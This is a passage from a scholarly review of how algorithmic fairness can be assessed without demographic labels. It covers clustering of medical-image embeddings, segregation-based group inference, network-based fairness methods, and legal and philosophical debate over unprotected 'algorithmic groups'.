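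One of A8's distinguishing features, needing an interpreter, is closer to the legal and social criteria for a marginalised population. It is a proxy for national origin, which US discrimination law protects, and the European Convention on Human Rights lists language itself as a protected ground. An X-ray can't show what language someone speaks, so the association must come from something else in the picture, perhaps the support devices that also marked the group. Whether the model performed worse on A8 depends on the metric. Its accuracy there was slightly above average, so an auditor who ranked clusters by accuracy would have passed over the group, but it missed 63% of the enlarged hearts in A8, compared with 53% overall.

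Neither association was prominent when the researchers repeated the analysis with embeddings from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text. One cluster again had pacemakers and PA projection among its listed features, but not Pacific Islander, and interpreters were not listed for any cluster. Instead, several clusters were associated with lung disease and one with older patients. Some differences could not be explained from the records. In the original analysis, two clusters with similar recorded characteristics differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity.

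### How weak is "weak alignment"?

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, went further and used clusters to train fairer models. They also fitted a Gaussian mixture to image embeddings, but let a statistical criterion choose the number of clusters. They measured how well the clusters matched demographic groups by average purity, which was 0.49 for gender and 0.22 for age in HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, and 0.10 for skin type in Fitzpatrick17K, another skin dataset. They concluded that values below 0.5 confirmed weak alignment.

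Average purity comes from the 2025 paper by Bissoto and colleagues:

AP = (1/|A|) · Σₐ max over s in Sₐ of n(s,a) / (n(s) + c)

Cluster s contains n(s) images, of which n(s,a) have the attribute value a, such as "female". Sₐ is the set of clusters in which a is the most common value. For each value, the formula takes the cluster in Sₐ where its share is highest, then averages these shares over all values. The constant c lowers the score of small clusters. The formula measures the precision of the best cluster for each value but ignores recall, so one small, pure cluster can score well even if most of the population is in other clusters.

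The score expected by chance depends on the attribute, so a cutoff of 0.5 can't suit both sex and skin type. If every cluster had the same proportion of men as the HAM10000 test set, 53%, men would be the majority in every cluster and women would contribute nothing, so average purity would be 0.53 / 2 = 0.27 before the correction. If women were a slight majority in one cluster, they would contribute more than 0.5 and the score would rise above 0.5. With random clusters of the sizes in this study, that would happen more than four times in five. Skin type has six values, so if the most common type made up 30% of every cluster, chance alone would give 0.3 / 6 = 0.05.

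The published make-up of the HAM10000 clusters allows a better test. The paper gives only percentages, but the cluster sizes below reproduce them and add up to 995, which is a tenth of the dataset and the size of the test set.

| Cluster | Images | Malignant | Men | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 187 | 0% | 49% | 21% |
| 1 | 97 | 19% | 39% | 30% |
| 2 | 266 | 3% | 46% | 26% |
| 3 | 22 | 27% | 45% | 45% |
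| 4 | 77 | 36% | 64% | 65% |
| 5 | 227 | 14% | 59% | 44% |
| 6 | 119 | 66% | 70% | 76% |
| All | 995 | 17% | 53% | 39% |

Without the correction, these figures give an average purity for gender of 0.65, well above the published 0.49. Much of the difference may come from the constant c, whose value neither paper gives. The alignment is weak, as Masroor and colleagues say, but knowing the cluster helps a little in guessing a patient's sex. Choosing the majority sex in each cluster is right for 58% of images, compared with 53% for always guessing "male". For age over or under 60, the figures are 70% and 61%. The alignment with sex is unlikely to be due to chance, since a chi-squared test on the counts gives 34 with six degrees of freedom, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries if the images were independent.

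Separate evidence supports this. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared image-only clusters with the recorded attribute most closely tied to a model's failures, using normalised mutual information. This score is 0 when the cluster gives no information about the attribute and 1 when it identifies the attribute completely. For age in retinal photographs, it was 0.08. In the 2025 study by Bissoto and colleagues, clusters of skin images matched visible traits such as a lesion's colour much better than patients' sex.

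### The cluster of older men

Cluster 6, where 70% of the images are of men and 76% are of people over 60, is the strongest candidate for a demographic match. Between 55 and 83 of its 119 images must show men over 60. Precision, recall and lift suggest a different description:

| Population | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 16% | 1.3 |
| People over 60 | 76% | 24% | 2.0 |
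| Malignant lesions | 66% | 47% | 3.9 |

The cluster corresponds to malignant lesions much better than to either demographic group. Precision alone would not have shown this, because it is lowest for malignancy. Since skin cancer becomes more common with age, a cluster of suspicious-looking lesions would contain many older patients even if age did not affect the images in any other way.

It is also unclear how badly the model serves this cluster. Masroor and colleagues rank clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and find higher (worse) scores where malignancy is common. Much of this pattern arises because outcomes are harder to predict in clusters that mix benign and malignant lesions. If a model gave every lesion in a cluster the cluster's own malignancy rate p, its Brier score would be p(1 − p), or 0.22 in cluster 6 and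 0 in cluster 0, where every lesion is benign. The actual scores were close to these, at 0.20 and almost 0.

### A guarantee for groups that the clusters don't separate

Masroor and colleagues also offer a proof that training on clusters protects demographic groups, in the sense that no demographic group's average loss can exceed the worst cluster's. The proof assumes that every demographic group is a union of whole clusters, so that each cluster contains, for example, only men or only women. They call their clustering assumptions mild, but this one does not hold in their own table, where every cluster contains both sexes and both age groups.

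The bound fails without the assumption. Suppose every cluster consists of seven men, each with a loss of 0, and three women, each with a loss of 1. Every cluster then has an average loss of 0.3, but the average loss for women is 1.

A weaker bound holds when losses can't be negative. If a group makes up at least a share s of every cluster, its average loss is at most the worst cluster's average divided by s. This covers the case where all of a cluster's loss falls on that group. Women make up at least 30% of every HAM10000 cluster, so their average loss could be up to 3.3 times the worst cluster's average. For a minority making up 5% of each cluster, the factor would be 20. Both this bound and the one from worst-case training protect small groups the least.

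### Fairness improved for most methods anyway

The training may still have worked even though the proof fails. Masroor and colleagues trained models with six methods, first using demographic labels and then clusters instead, and measured the difference in AUC between the best- and worst-served demographic groups. With FairDi, which trains a specialist model for each group and combines them into one, this gap fell from 0.082 with demographic labels to 0.067 with clusters. It also narrowed for four other methods, though for one of them only from 0.094 to 0.093. For FaMI, it widened from 0.095 to 0.106, about the same as with ordinary training (0.105).

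FaMI removes information about group membership from the model's internal representation of an image, such as traces of sex or age when it uses demographic labels. When it uses clusters, it removes aspects of appearance instead, which doesn't require the model to treat men and women more alike. FaMI's overall AUC rose from 0.858 to 0.867 when it used clusters, while AUC for the worst-served group stayed at 0.811. The gap therefore widened because results improved for people who were already better served.

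The other methods could plausibly have improved even if their clusters didn't match demographic groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built datasets in which a visible feature predicted the label during training but not during testing. In their chest X-rays, the feature was a pacemaker, the label was fluid around the lungs, and the demographic groups were the two sexes. The misleading pattern held for 95% of one group's training images and 80% of the other's, so a model that relied on it would work better for one group than the other.

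They then retrained models using different groupings and measured accuracy for the worse-served group, averaged over two training methods:

| Grouping used in training | Accuracy for the worse-served group |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% |
| Demographic group | 69.4% |
| Random groups | 69.3% |
| Misleading feature and label | 77.9% |

Giving equal weight to every combination of pacemaker and disease breaks the link between the two, which helps the sex that suffered more from it, whereas weighting men and women equally leaves the link intact within each sex. Clusters can also break such a link if they separate images by a misleading visual feature. This experiment used a known, planted bias, so it shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't show that it explains the results on skin images.

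Another, simpler explanation is that dividing patients by both sex and four age bands gives eight groups, some with few images to learn from. In either case, the useful test would be to replace the clusters with random groups of the same sizes, but Masroor and colleagues did not report one. They tried adding demographic attributes to the embeddings before clustering, which made the results worse on nearly every measure.

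The averages cover seven ways of grouping patients. Five divide the same skin-lesion dataset by sex and age, one divides a breast-cancer dataset by age, and one uses skin type. Skin type is the closest of these to a historically marginalised population, but the table doesn't show its results separately, so the averages could have improved with little or no benefit for people with darker skin.

### Chest drains and the gap between the sexes

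Slice discovery has also helped explain a known demographic gap. Models that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, performed differently for men and women, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. Earlier researchers had tested whether breast shadows were the cause and dismissed the idea.

Olesen and colleagues clustered patients with and without pneumothorax separately, using the diagnostic model's own embeddings. The clusters on which the model performed best and worst differed in how many patients had chest drains. In both datasets, the model gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to X-rays that showed a drain, whether or not the patient had the condition. A drain is the standard treatment for pneumothorax, so the model had learned to use the treatment as a sign of the disease. In one dataset, 49.5% of men with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women.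 In the other, the proportions were almost equal among patients with pneumothorax but differed among those without it (23.0% of men and 14.7% of women).

The researchers then tested performance on two versions of the second dataset's test images. The difference between men and women was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not when the same proportion of each sex had drains (p > 0.1). This supports their conclusion that drains caused a large part of the gap, although a non-significant difference is not necessarily zero and the slices also differed in patients' other diseases.

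The evidence is weaker for atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses. Among patients without the condition, ECG cables appeared in 95% of the labelled images from the worst-performing slice and 10% of those from the best-performing one. The researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled these images themselves. They also did not repeat the comparison with cables balanced between the sexes, so it remains a hypothesis that cables explain the gap.

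In both cases, the method found groups of images with and without drains or cables, rather than a group of women. The researchers needed sex labels to connect these groups with the gap.

### Technical cause or unequal care

These results may mean that acquisition factors (how and when the picture was taken and what devices are in it) are the real cause of demographic gaps. If so, an auditor should correct the model's reliance on drains or projection to close the gap. The pneumothorax study supports this reading, as does *RadDiff* (2026). *RadDiff* examined a model that underdiagnosed Asian patients relative to white ones, and attributes the model's ability to predict race largely to non-biological cues in the images.

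The way the X-rays were taken does not easily explain the results for Black patients in the 2026 study by Bissoto and colleagues. Specificity was 0.93 for PA X-rays and 0.94 for AP ones, and 0.94 for frontal views, side views and images with support devices. A different mix of any one of these could not by itself lower specificity to the 0.89 found for Black patients. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) tabulates a dataset in which 69% of Black patients' frontal X-rays were AP, compared with 76% of white patients'. A difference of that size would explain about one percentage point of the 17-point gap in sensitivity between the two groups. Combinations of factors, or unrecorded ones, might explain more. The model may also have detected race itself, or features that go with it, and become more likely to predict an enlarged heart.

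The other reading is that acquisition factors hide unequal care. A drain is in the picture because a doctor decided to insert it, and an X-ray taken in bed may mean the patient reached hospital late. If one population waits longer for treatment, balancing the test images by drains removes that delay's effect from the comparison. The model's reliance on drains is also most dangerous for patients who don't yet have one, because their pneumothorax may still need to be found. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* points out that a false report of good health can deny patients treatment when they need it most.

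Both readings can be true, because a technical shortcut can turn unequal care into unequal accuracy. But the evidence for the shortcut is much stronger than the evidence for unequal care. The difference in drains between men and women could reflect delayed treatment or smaller collapses that needed no drain. Projection doesn't fit a simple account of disadvantage, since white patients had the largest share of AP X-rays in the 2023 figures. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how ill the patients were and how long they had waited, then compare men and women, or patients with and without an interpreter, who arrived in similar condition.

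## Inferring race-like groups from patterns of segregation

The clusters of medical images formed around the features that varied most, such as devices, lesions and beam direction. In 2019, Benthall and Haynes proposed looking for groups in how people are segregated into different neighbourhoods and social circles. Their proposal is the most direct attempt at a method designed to find socially meaningful groups, because segregation has helped keep racial categories in place.

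Benthall and Haynes argue that a system that ignores race learns and passes on the inequality already present in society, while one that uses racial labels, even to correct unfair outcomes, entrenches categories that exist to rank people. They describe racial inequality as a cycle. Institutions and other people assign racial categories to bodies, and the categories sort people into different places and social circles. The separated groups then get unequal opportunities, and their unequal outcomes become the basis for the categories. Benthall and Haynes want to break this cycle by inferring groups from patterns of segregation, then using ordinary fairness methods to treat those groups alike.

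Residential separation is easy to find in the United States. *Deconstructing Mobility Segregation* (2025) reports that a single racial or ethnic group made up at least half the residents in 67% of New York City's 2,327 census tracts, the small areas into which the census divides the city. However, 631 tracts had a white majority and 403 a Black one, but only 141 had an Asian majority, so the pattern is much weaker for some populations than for others.

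### Four tracts and a threshold

The spatial method has four steps:

1. Record yes-or-no features of each person that relate to appearance, social class and national origin.
2. Add up the features of the residents of each tract and normalise the totals.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of features that varies most between tracts.
4. Calculate each person's score on that combination, and put everyone above a threshold in the group.

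Take an invented city with four tracts of equal population, and normalise by dividing each total by the number of residents:

| Tract | Darker skin | Low income | Parent born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Skin colour and income rise and fall together across the tracts, so the first principal component combines them. It accounts for 94% of the variation between tracts, and a person's score on it is

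0.81 × (darker skin) + 0.57 × (low income) + 0.10 × (parent born abroad)

where each feature is 1 or 0. Address plays no further part. A poor person with darker skin scores at least 1.38 even in tract 4, and a well-off person with lighter skin scores at most 0.10 even in tract 1. The found group therefore consists of people who resemble the residents of segregated tracts, wherever they live.

Benthall and Haynes don't say how to set the threshold, but it decides what kind of group emerges:

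| Threshold | Who is in the group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Everyone with darker skin or a low income |
| 0.7 | Everyone with darker skin |
| 1.0 | Only people with both darker skin and a low income |

The same component can thus yield a group based on appearance alone or one based on both appearance and class, depending on the threshold. An analyst without racial labels has no obvious reason to prefer one threshold to another.

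The choice of features matters as much. Suppose tracts 2 and 3 are next to a university and 80% of their residents are students, while tracts 1 and 4 have no students. If the analyst adds student status to the data, it varies more between tracts than the combination of skin colour and income does, so the first component depends on student status alone and the race-like combination becomes the second. Benthall and Haynes expect later components to reflect other elements of racial segregation, but someone has to examine them and judge which ones do.

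Small populations are at a disadvantage even when their segregation is severe. The most basic measure of segregation, the dissimilarity index, compares how two groups are spread over the tracts:

D = ½ Σᵢ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of each group in tract i, and W and B are their totals in the city. D is 0 if both groups have the same distribution and 1 if they never share a tract. For people with darker and lighter skin in the example, D is 0.60. A minority that made up 10% of tract 1 and lived nowhere else would have a D of 0.77 against everyone else, so it would be more segregated than the skin-colour groups. But its share of residents would vary only from 0% to 10% across tracts, so it would contribute about a fiftieth as much variance as skin colour. Rescaling every feature to have the same variance would help, but the proposal doesn't specify this.

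Tract boundaries can also hide segregation. If officials merged tract 1 with tract 4 and tract 2 with tract 3, darker-skinned people would be half the residents of each new tract. D would fall to 0 even though nobody had moved. Benthall and Haynes acknowledge this criticism of tract-based measures but assume a suitable choice of tracts.

The method needs sensitive data, though not racial labels. Benthall and Haynes suggest deriving appearance from photographs, and note that many jurisdictions protect biometric data. A version that records national origin isn't strictly demographic-unaware, because national origin is a protected attribute. Someone must also decide where "darker skin" begins, which reintroduces some of the judgement involved in assigning race.

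### Segregation in a network

Benthall and Haynes also sketch a method for social networks, because people who live near each other can still socialise separately. It relies on homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. The method adds together the features of the two people in each connected pair. It then finds the combination of features that varies most between pairs, scores each person on it and applies a threshold, as before.

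The last step is to measure how separate the resulting groups are, using the assortativity coefficient:

r = (Σᵢ eᵢᵢ − Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ)

Σᵢ eᵢᵢ is the share of connections that stay within a group. Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ is the share expected if people connected without regard to group, given how many connections each group has. A value of 1 means every connection stays within a group, and 0 means there is no more contact within groups than chance would produce.

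In *Mixing patterns in networks* (2003), Newman applied this formula to heterosexual partnerships in San Francisco recorded in a 1992 study. Both partners were in the same racial or ethnic category in 73.7% of partnerships, compared with 30.8% expected by chance. This gives r = (0.737 − 0.308) / (1 − 0.308) = 0.62, which is strong separation.

A single coefficient for a whole network can hide a segregated pocket if people elsewhere mix more than chance would predict. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) presents five small networks that all have an r of 0 but very different local patterns.

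Unlike the spatial method, the network method can also favour a trait that has no influence on friendship over one that completely segregates people. Suppose half the people in a network are women, friendships ignore sex, and everyone has the same number of friends. The number of women in a pair of friends is 0, 1 or 2, with a variance of 0.5. Now suppose a minority making up 10% of the network has no friends outside itself. The number of its members in a pair is 0 or 2, with a variance of only 0.36. If these are the only two features, the first component will follow sex instead of minority membership. The assortativity coefficient, r, is 0 for sex and 1 for the minority, so an analyst could avoid this error by ranking candidate groups by r instead of by variance.

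### What data on real places suggest

Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested their design, and no published implementation appears to have followed. They proposed testing it by collecting racial labels for a population, either self-identified or assigned by others, and calculating how well the components capture the differences. If the components captured these differences poorly, one could argue that the system does not address racial inequality.

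Researchers have run related analyses for other purposes, with mixed results. *Manifold Cities* (2018) used diffusion maps, another way of reducing many variables to a few dimensions, on British census data. In a typical city, the two most important dimensions were the density of university students and economic deprivation, and ethnic origin was not among the major ones. *Study of the Diffusion Map method in the context of social science* (2025) reanalysed the same data, covering 3,634 small areas in and around Bristol, because it isn't obvious why students should matter so much in describing a country's population.

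American analyses suggest that such groups would reflect class, sometimes combined with race. *Socioeconomic biases in urban mixing patterns of US metropolitan areas* (2021) applied principal component analysis to 78 socioeconomic features from the census. The first component accounted for 93.5% of the variance, and income measures had the largest weights. *Who Votes for Library Bonds?* (2021) describes a similar analysis of voting precincts, in which the first component combined renting, minority population and low income. It called this component "Low SES", for socioeconomic status. A threshold on this component would not separate a poor white tenant from a minority homeowner in any simple way.

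None of these is a fair test of the proposal, since many of the variables have little to do with race and the researchers classified places rather than people. Benthall and Haynes could respond by using only features connected with appearance, class and origin, which would keep students from emerging as a group. This would make a racial component more likely, but partly because the analyst had chosen the features that make up race in advance.

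Benthall and Haynes also see value in a mismatch. They think a race-like dimension of segregation that no official category recognises would suggest an active form of discrimination that politics has overlooked. This is possible, but separation has many causes. Students, for example, live near one another because student housing is near universities. To support a claim of discrimination, a researcher would need to show that other people treat members of the group worse, not only that the group lives apart.

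### Whether race-like groups can replace race

Hanna and colleagues agree that fairness research has used racial categories uncritically, and they approve of tailoring a measure to a specific inequality such as spatial segregation. But they call it "a grave error" to replace race with inferred categories, because people will keep sorting one another by race.

Benthall and Haynes could best reply that people infer race from appearance, class and ancestry, so a group built from these cues should contain many of the same people. In the four-tract example, this holds at a threshold of 0.7, but at 1.0 the group omits everyone with darker skin who isn't poor. Benthall and Haynes cite research by Raj Chetty and colleagues, which found that Black children had less upward mobility than white children even when their families had comparable incomes, education and wealth, and when they lived on the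 same block and attended the same school. A group that mixes race with class could miss these children despite their disadvantage. Only racial labels would reveal the omission, so the inferred groups can supplement such labels but can't safely replace them.

Race works differently in courts, schools and workplaces, and Hanna and colleagues also doubt that a measure built on housing would make sense in all of them. An analyst could partly address this by replacing tracts with schools or employers, or by using the network version. That would suit a study of school segregation. It would be less useful for police stops, where what matters is the race an officer perceives, whether or not the person lives or works among people who look similar.

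Hanna and colleagues also warn that people will read race-like measures as race. Customers of ancestry-testing companies already treat genetic ancestry as race, despite researchers' warnings. An organisation could reduce this risk by keeping the inferred groups inside its fairness software and never displaying them as personal labels.

Benthall and Haynes recount a case that shows why that restraint matters. Facebook once let advertisers target US users by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages and posts they engaged with. Although the company insisted that this was not the same thing as race, advertisers could use it as a stand-in for race. Journalists at ProPublica found that the feature let advertisers illegally exclude Black, Asian and Hispanic people from housing advertisements, and Facebook then withdrew it.

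### Using a network without forming groups

A later method uses homophily but assigns nobody to a group. Liu, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, first place each person on a kind of map, so that people with connections to one another lie close together. They use positions on this map to calculate how similar each pair is. They then replace each person's outcome with an average over the whole network, in which similar people count for more:

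smoothed outcomeᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼyⱼ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ

Here yⱼ is person j's outcome and Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between people i and j. Inequality between these averages replaces inequality between groups.

In a network of four people, A and B are close friends, and so are C and D. Each person has a similarity of 1 with themselves, 0.8 with their friend and 0.1 with each of the others. If a lender approves A and B but refuses C and D, the smoothed outcomes for A, B, C and D are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, a large gap between the two pairs. If it approves A and C instead, the outcomes are 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.45. The lender approves two people in both cases, but in the second it approves one from each pair. When similarity is 1 within known groups and 0 between them, the calculation gives the ordinary group averages.

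Liu, Do and colleagues tested the method on four networks for which they had group labels:

| Network | Known groups | Assortativity (r) |
|---|---|---|
| US political blogs | Liberal, conservative | 0.81 |
| Emails at a European research institution | Eight departments | 0.72 |
| Last.fm users in Asia | Nine countries | 0.90 |
| Deezer users in Europe | Two genders | 0.02 |

In one experiment, the researchers first gave favourable labels only to members of certain groups, then used the network to redistribute the labels. Inequality between liberal and conservative blogs fell from 0.85 to 0.04, and between departments from 2.45 to 0.09. This required changing about 30% of the labels. The initial labels were much more unequal than those in most real systems.

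They also compared their method with Louvain, an algorithm that divides a network into communities with many internal connections. On Last.fm, where they balanced which artists the system recommended to users in different countries, the two methods did about equally well. Liu, Do and colleagues explain that Louvain was very good at identifying the countries, but they don't report how closely its communities overlapped with them. On the political blogs, Louvain wrongly split off small, disconnected communities. In a test of how to spread information fairly, trying to help the worst-served community then produced very high inequality between liberals and conservatives.

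Neither method reduced gender gaps on Deezer without unacceptable trade-offs. They did no better than a method that ignored the network and tried to equalise outcomes between individuals, and far worse than one that used each user's gender. Liu, Do and colleagues blame the small number of connections. The coefficient of 0.02 suggests the more basic problem is that users connected almost without regard to gender, so even a much denser network of this kind would contain little information about it.

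The test conditions were otherwise favourable. The researchers removed Last.fm and Deezer users with fewer than five connections and groups with fewer than 100 members, which excluded isolated people and small minorities. In the information experiment, they reported the version of the map that most reduced inequality between the labelled groups, although other versions gave similar results. None of the networks had race labels. Gender, the clearest case of a protected attribute, was the one for which the method failed.

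Homophily based on other characteristics can also distort the measure. Liu, Do and colleagues prove limits on this distortion for a simple case with two groups of equal size, where half of all people get a good outcome. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other get the good outcome, so the true inequality is 0.04. If other characteristics influence similarity as strongly as group membership does, the method could report anything from 0.01 to 0.28. A large value might therefore reflect some other division, such as that between football fans and everyone else.

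Even the degree of homophily doesn't reliably predict whether a network method will work. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) reports that when homophily is held constant, fairness in predicting new connections still depends on other aspects of a network's structure. In *Grad2Fair*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for demographic differences in the gradients of a network model's errors. These gradients separated two demographic groups almost completely in German credit data but not at all in Pokec-z, a social network.

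Avoiding explicit groups does not remove all the privacy risk either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that a map of a network can encode sensitive attributes that nobody supplied. Someone with access to the map might be able to label people by those attributes, even though the operator never has to.

### What segregation adds, and whom it misses

There is more reason to expect socially meaningful groups from the segregation approach than from clustering arbitrary features. K-means can separate people by any feature that varies among them, but the spatial method discards variation within tracts, so a trait that is equally common everywhere, such as left-handedness, has no influence on the groups. The groups reflect only differences that coincide with where people live, and in many places laws and institutions helped create those differences. The method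 can also adapt to local conditions, whereas a fixed list of American racial categories would be of little use where caste or Romani ethnicity matters more. Liu, Do and colleagues cite social research that ranks race and ethnicity first among sources of homophily in personal life, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender.

The same property makes the approach unsuitable for populations that live among everyone else. Angelina Wang (2025) points out in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that US neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender, and that men and women interact closely despite sexism. The San Francisco partnerships were strongly assortative by race, but every one joined a man and a woman, so the coefficient for sex is −1, the lowest possible value. Sociologists have long measured racial prejudice by asking people whether they would marry someone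 from another group, but Wang observes that this question reveals little about a heterosexual person's sexism.

Sex can matter even within a racially segregated population. Chetty and colleagues found that the gap in mobility between Black and white children came entirely from differences among men. If every tract has equal numbers of men and women, a component based on tracts gives sex no weight, so it can't distinguish Black men from Black women.

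Disabled people may live with non-disabled relatives in every part of a city, and some disabilities are not visible. Gay people may have no distinctive neighbourhood either. Segregation patterns would also not reveal an ethnic minority with one or two families in each tract, even if every landlord and employer in the city treated its members badly.

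## When a found group matches no recognised category

Methods based on segregation can miss people who live among everyone else, even when discrimination against them is well documented. A method can also find people whom a system treats badly but who have no name, history or legal protection as a group. Suppose a lender's model refuses 30% of creditworthy applicants who fill in the form without capital letters, compared with 10% of other creditworthy applicants. The gap appears again among new applicants. The lender then obtains demographic data and finds that applicants who skip capital letters do not differ from the others in ethnicity, sex, age or religion.

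The legal scholar Wachter (2022) reports in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that some lenders take capital letters into account. She calls groups that match no protected population "algorithmic groups". Some are easy to understand, such as dog owners and video gamers, but others make no sense to a human observer, such as people whose photographs share a certain arrangement of pixels.

### Why European courts are unlikely to protect these groups

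EU directives list the grounds on which discrimination is unlawful, and the EU's Court of Justice has been reluctant to add to the list. Wachter gives several examples:

- *Obesity:* in a case brought for a Danish worker, Karsten Kaltoft, the court held that obesity is not a protected ground of its own. It counts only where it amounts to a disability.
- *Sickness:* in the Chacón Navas case, the court refused to treat sickness either as a disability or as a new ground.
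- *Age combined with sexual orientation:* David Parris's civil partner could receive a survivor's pension only if they had formed their partnership before Parris turned 60, when civil partnerships were not yet legal. The court found no discrimination by age or by orientation taken separately, and refused to recognise a new category that combined them.

Most people would recognise all of these groups, so Wachter thinks the court is very unlikely to do more for video gamers. Some legal instruments have open lists of protected grounds, but a new ground must still resemble the existing ones. Scholars usually justify protecting a group because its defining trait can't be changed, reflects a choice central to people's lives, or is irrelevant to merit, or because the group has a history of oppression or is socially salient. People who skip capital letters would have difficulty meeting almost any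 of these criteria. The same person may even belong to the group for one application but not the next.

Legislatures have sometimes extended legal protection further than courts have. US law forbids employers and health insurers to discriminate based on genetic information, although people with a genetic predisposition are not a traditionally stigmatised group. Quebec bans discrimination based on "social condition", which includes poverty. A group's absence from the current list of protected categories therefore doesn't settle whether it should be included.

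### Artificial immutability

Wachter bases the argument for protecting algorithmic groups on the purpose of discrimination law. Scholars disagree about whether the law serves equality, liberty or dignity, but most accept that it should help people gain access to education, work, credit and housing, and so plan their own lives. To plan, people need criteria that they can know in advance and that are reasonably stable, sensibly connected to the decision and ethically acceptable. Someone who knows that a university wants good grades can study for them, but nobody can prepare for an unknown rule about capital letters, so in practice they have no more control over it than over a trait they were born with.

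Wachter calls this artificial immutability and identifies five sources of it:

- *Opacity:* people don't know what group they are in or what defines it. An insurance customer may not know that living in a flat numbered 4A, rather than 4, raises the price.
- *Vagueness:* people know roughly what counts but can't act on it. A bank might disclose that it considers applicants' Facebook friends, without explaining which friends help or how much they matter.
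- *Instability:* the criteria change as the model learns from new data. An applicant might spend a year reducing card debt, only to find that the latest version of the model gives more weight to something else.
- *Involuntariness and invisibility:* the system records things people can't control or don't notice. Software for job interviews can track eye movements, sweat and heartbeat.
- *Lack of a social concept:* the group has no meaning outside the system. A person can't decide to leave a group defined by clicking patterns for which nobody has a word.

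Disclosure would not solve all of these problems, because learning that software tracks eye movements doesn't give a job candidate control over them. Wachter also accepts that it is sometimes fair to base a decision on an immutable trait, such as a pilot's eyesight. She has proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require an organisation to show in advance that its data is an acceptable basis for the decision, its inferences are relevant, and its methods are reliable.

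The theory fits some found groups better than others. If the lender published its rule about capital letters, applicants could change how they type, and most of the artificial immutability would disappear. Wachter is also writing about groups that a system uses to make decisions, and a group that an auditor finds afterwards may not be one of them. The lender's model may never have used capital letters, which may only be the easiest way to describe the people for whom its predictions are wrong.

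The harm she describes also doesn't depend on belonging to a group. A single applicant whom a model rejected for an unknowable reason would lose just as much control. Her argument is therefore a reason to protect people in a found group whether or not it matches a marginalised population, but it doesn't make the group marginalised.

### Unfair treatment without discrimination

Many philosophers would say that the applicants who skip capital letters have suffered an error, perhaps a serious one, but not discrimination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard accounts of discrimination require the group to be socially salient. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) holds that merely differentiating between people isn't wrongful, but that differentiating between them because they belong to different socially salient groups often is.

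Wachter explains that other theories reach a similar result for different reasons. Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination contributes to the subordination of a group that already has less power than others. If a government denied basic goods to a random set of people, it would fail to treat them as equals, but this would not be wrongful discrimination in the legal sense. Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people and the person responsible has the power to put them down. A rule about capital letters implies nothing about anyone's worth, and neither the applicants nor the lender may know that the group exists.

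These theories have a practical advantage. Every imperfect model makes mistakes about some people, and with enough features an auditor can usually find a description that fits many of them. If every such group counted as a victim of discrimination, the term "discrimination" would no longer distinguish a lender that refuses Black applicants from one that makes ordinary forecasting errors.

Benjamin Eidelson dissents. He holds that an employer who hires by eye colour discriminates, even though eye colour isn't socially salient, because the wrong in discrimination is a failure to respect people as individuals. He leaves open whether this case is wrongful.

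Wachter and her opponents disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. For Wachter, it is wrong because people lose control over their lives and their access to basic goods, which can happen to a member of any group. Under theories of salience, subordination and demeaning treatment, the wrong depends on the relations between groups in a society, so the group must exist outside the data. Better measurements of error rates can't settle this disagreement, but both sides can agree that the lender should fix its model.

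Kathleen Creel and Hellman, whom Wachter cites, argue that arbitrary exclusion on a large scale needs justification, even though an isolated arbitrary decision isn't a moral concern in itself. An applicant refused by one lender can try another, but if every lender buys the same model, the same people may be unable to borrow anywhere.

A group that lacked social meaning can also gain it when the classification is widely used. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, applies the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of interactive kinds, which are categories whose members change because of how others classify them. People whom lenders label "subprime" pay higher interest, which makes financial trouble more likely and seems to confirm the label. Gamal (2026) goes further in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, arguing that a company creates racialised groups when it sorts people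 by traits it treats as fixed and gives the resulting groups unequal opportunities. This use of "racialised" is much broader than Haslanger's, which requires bodily features that people associate with ancestry.

Gamal says the consequences of this sorting are still unknown. An audit of one lender could not show that a found group had become socially salient.

### Marginalised people whom nobody has recorded

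Some populations with a long history of mistreatment, such as lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and other queer people, rarely appear in datasets. In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) note that, besides the usual obstacles to collecting demographic data, a record of being queer can endanger people where the state or others persecute them. They add that these identities can change over time and between social settings, so some characteristics may be "fundamentally unmeasurable".

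Tomasev and colleagues therefore saw promise in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), two methods that give extra weight to people a model serves badly. They write that the methods "apply by definition to any marginalised group", because neither requires knowing who belongs to the group. This is true only in a limited sense, since DRO's guarantee covers groups above a minimum size and ARL can single out a group only if it is identifiable from the data.

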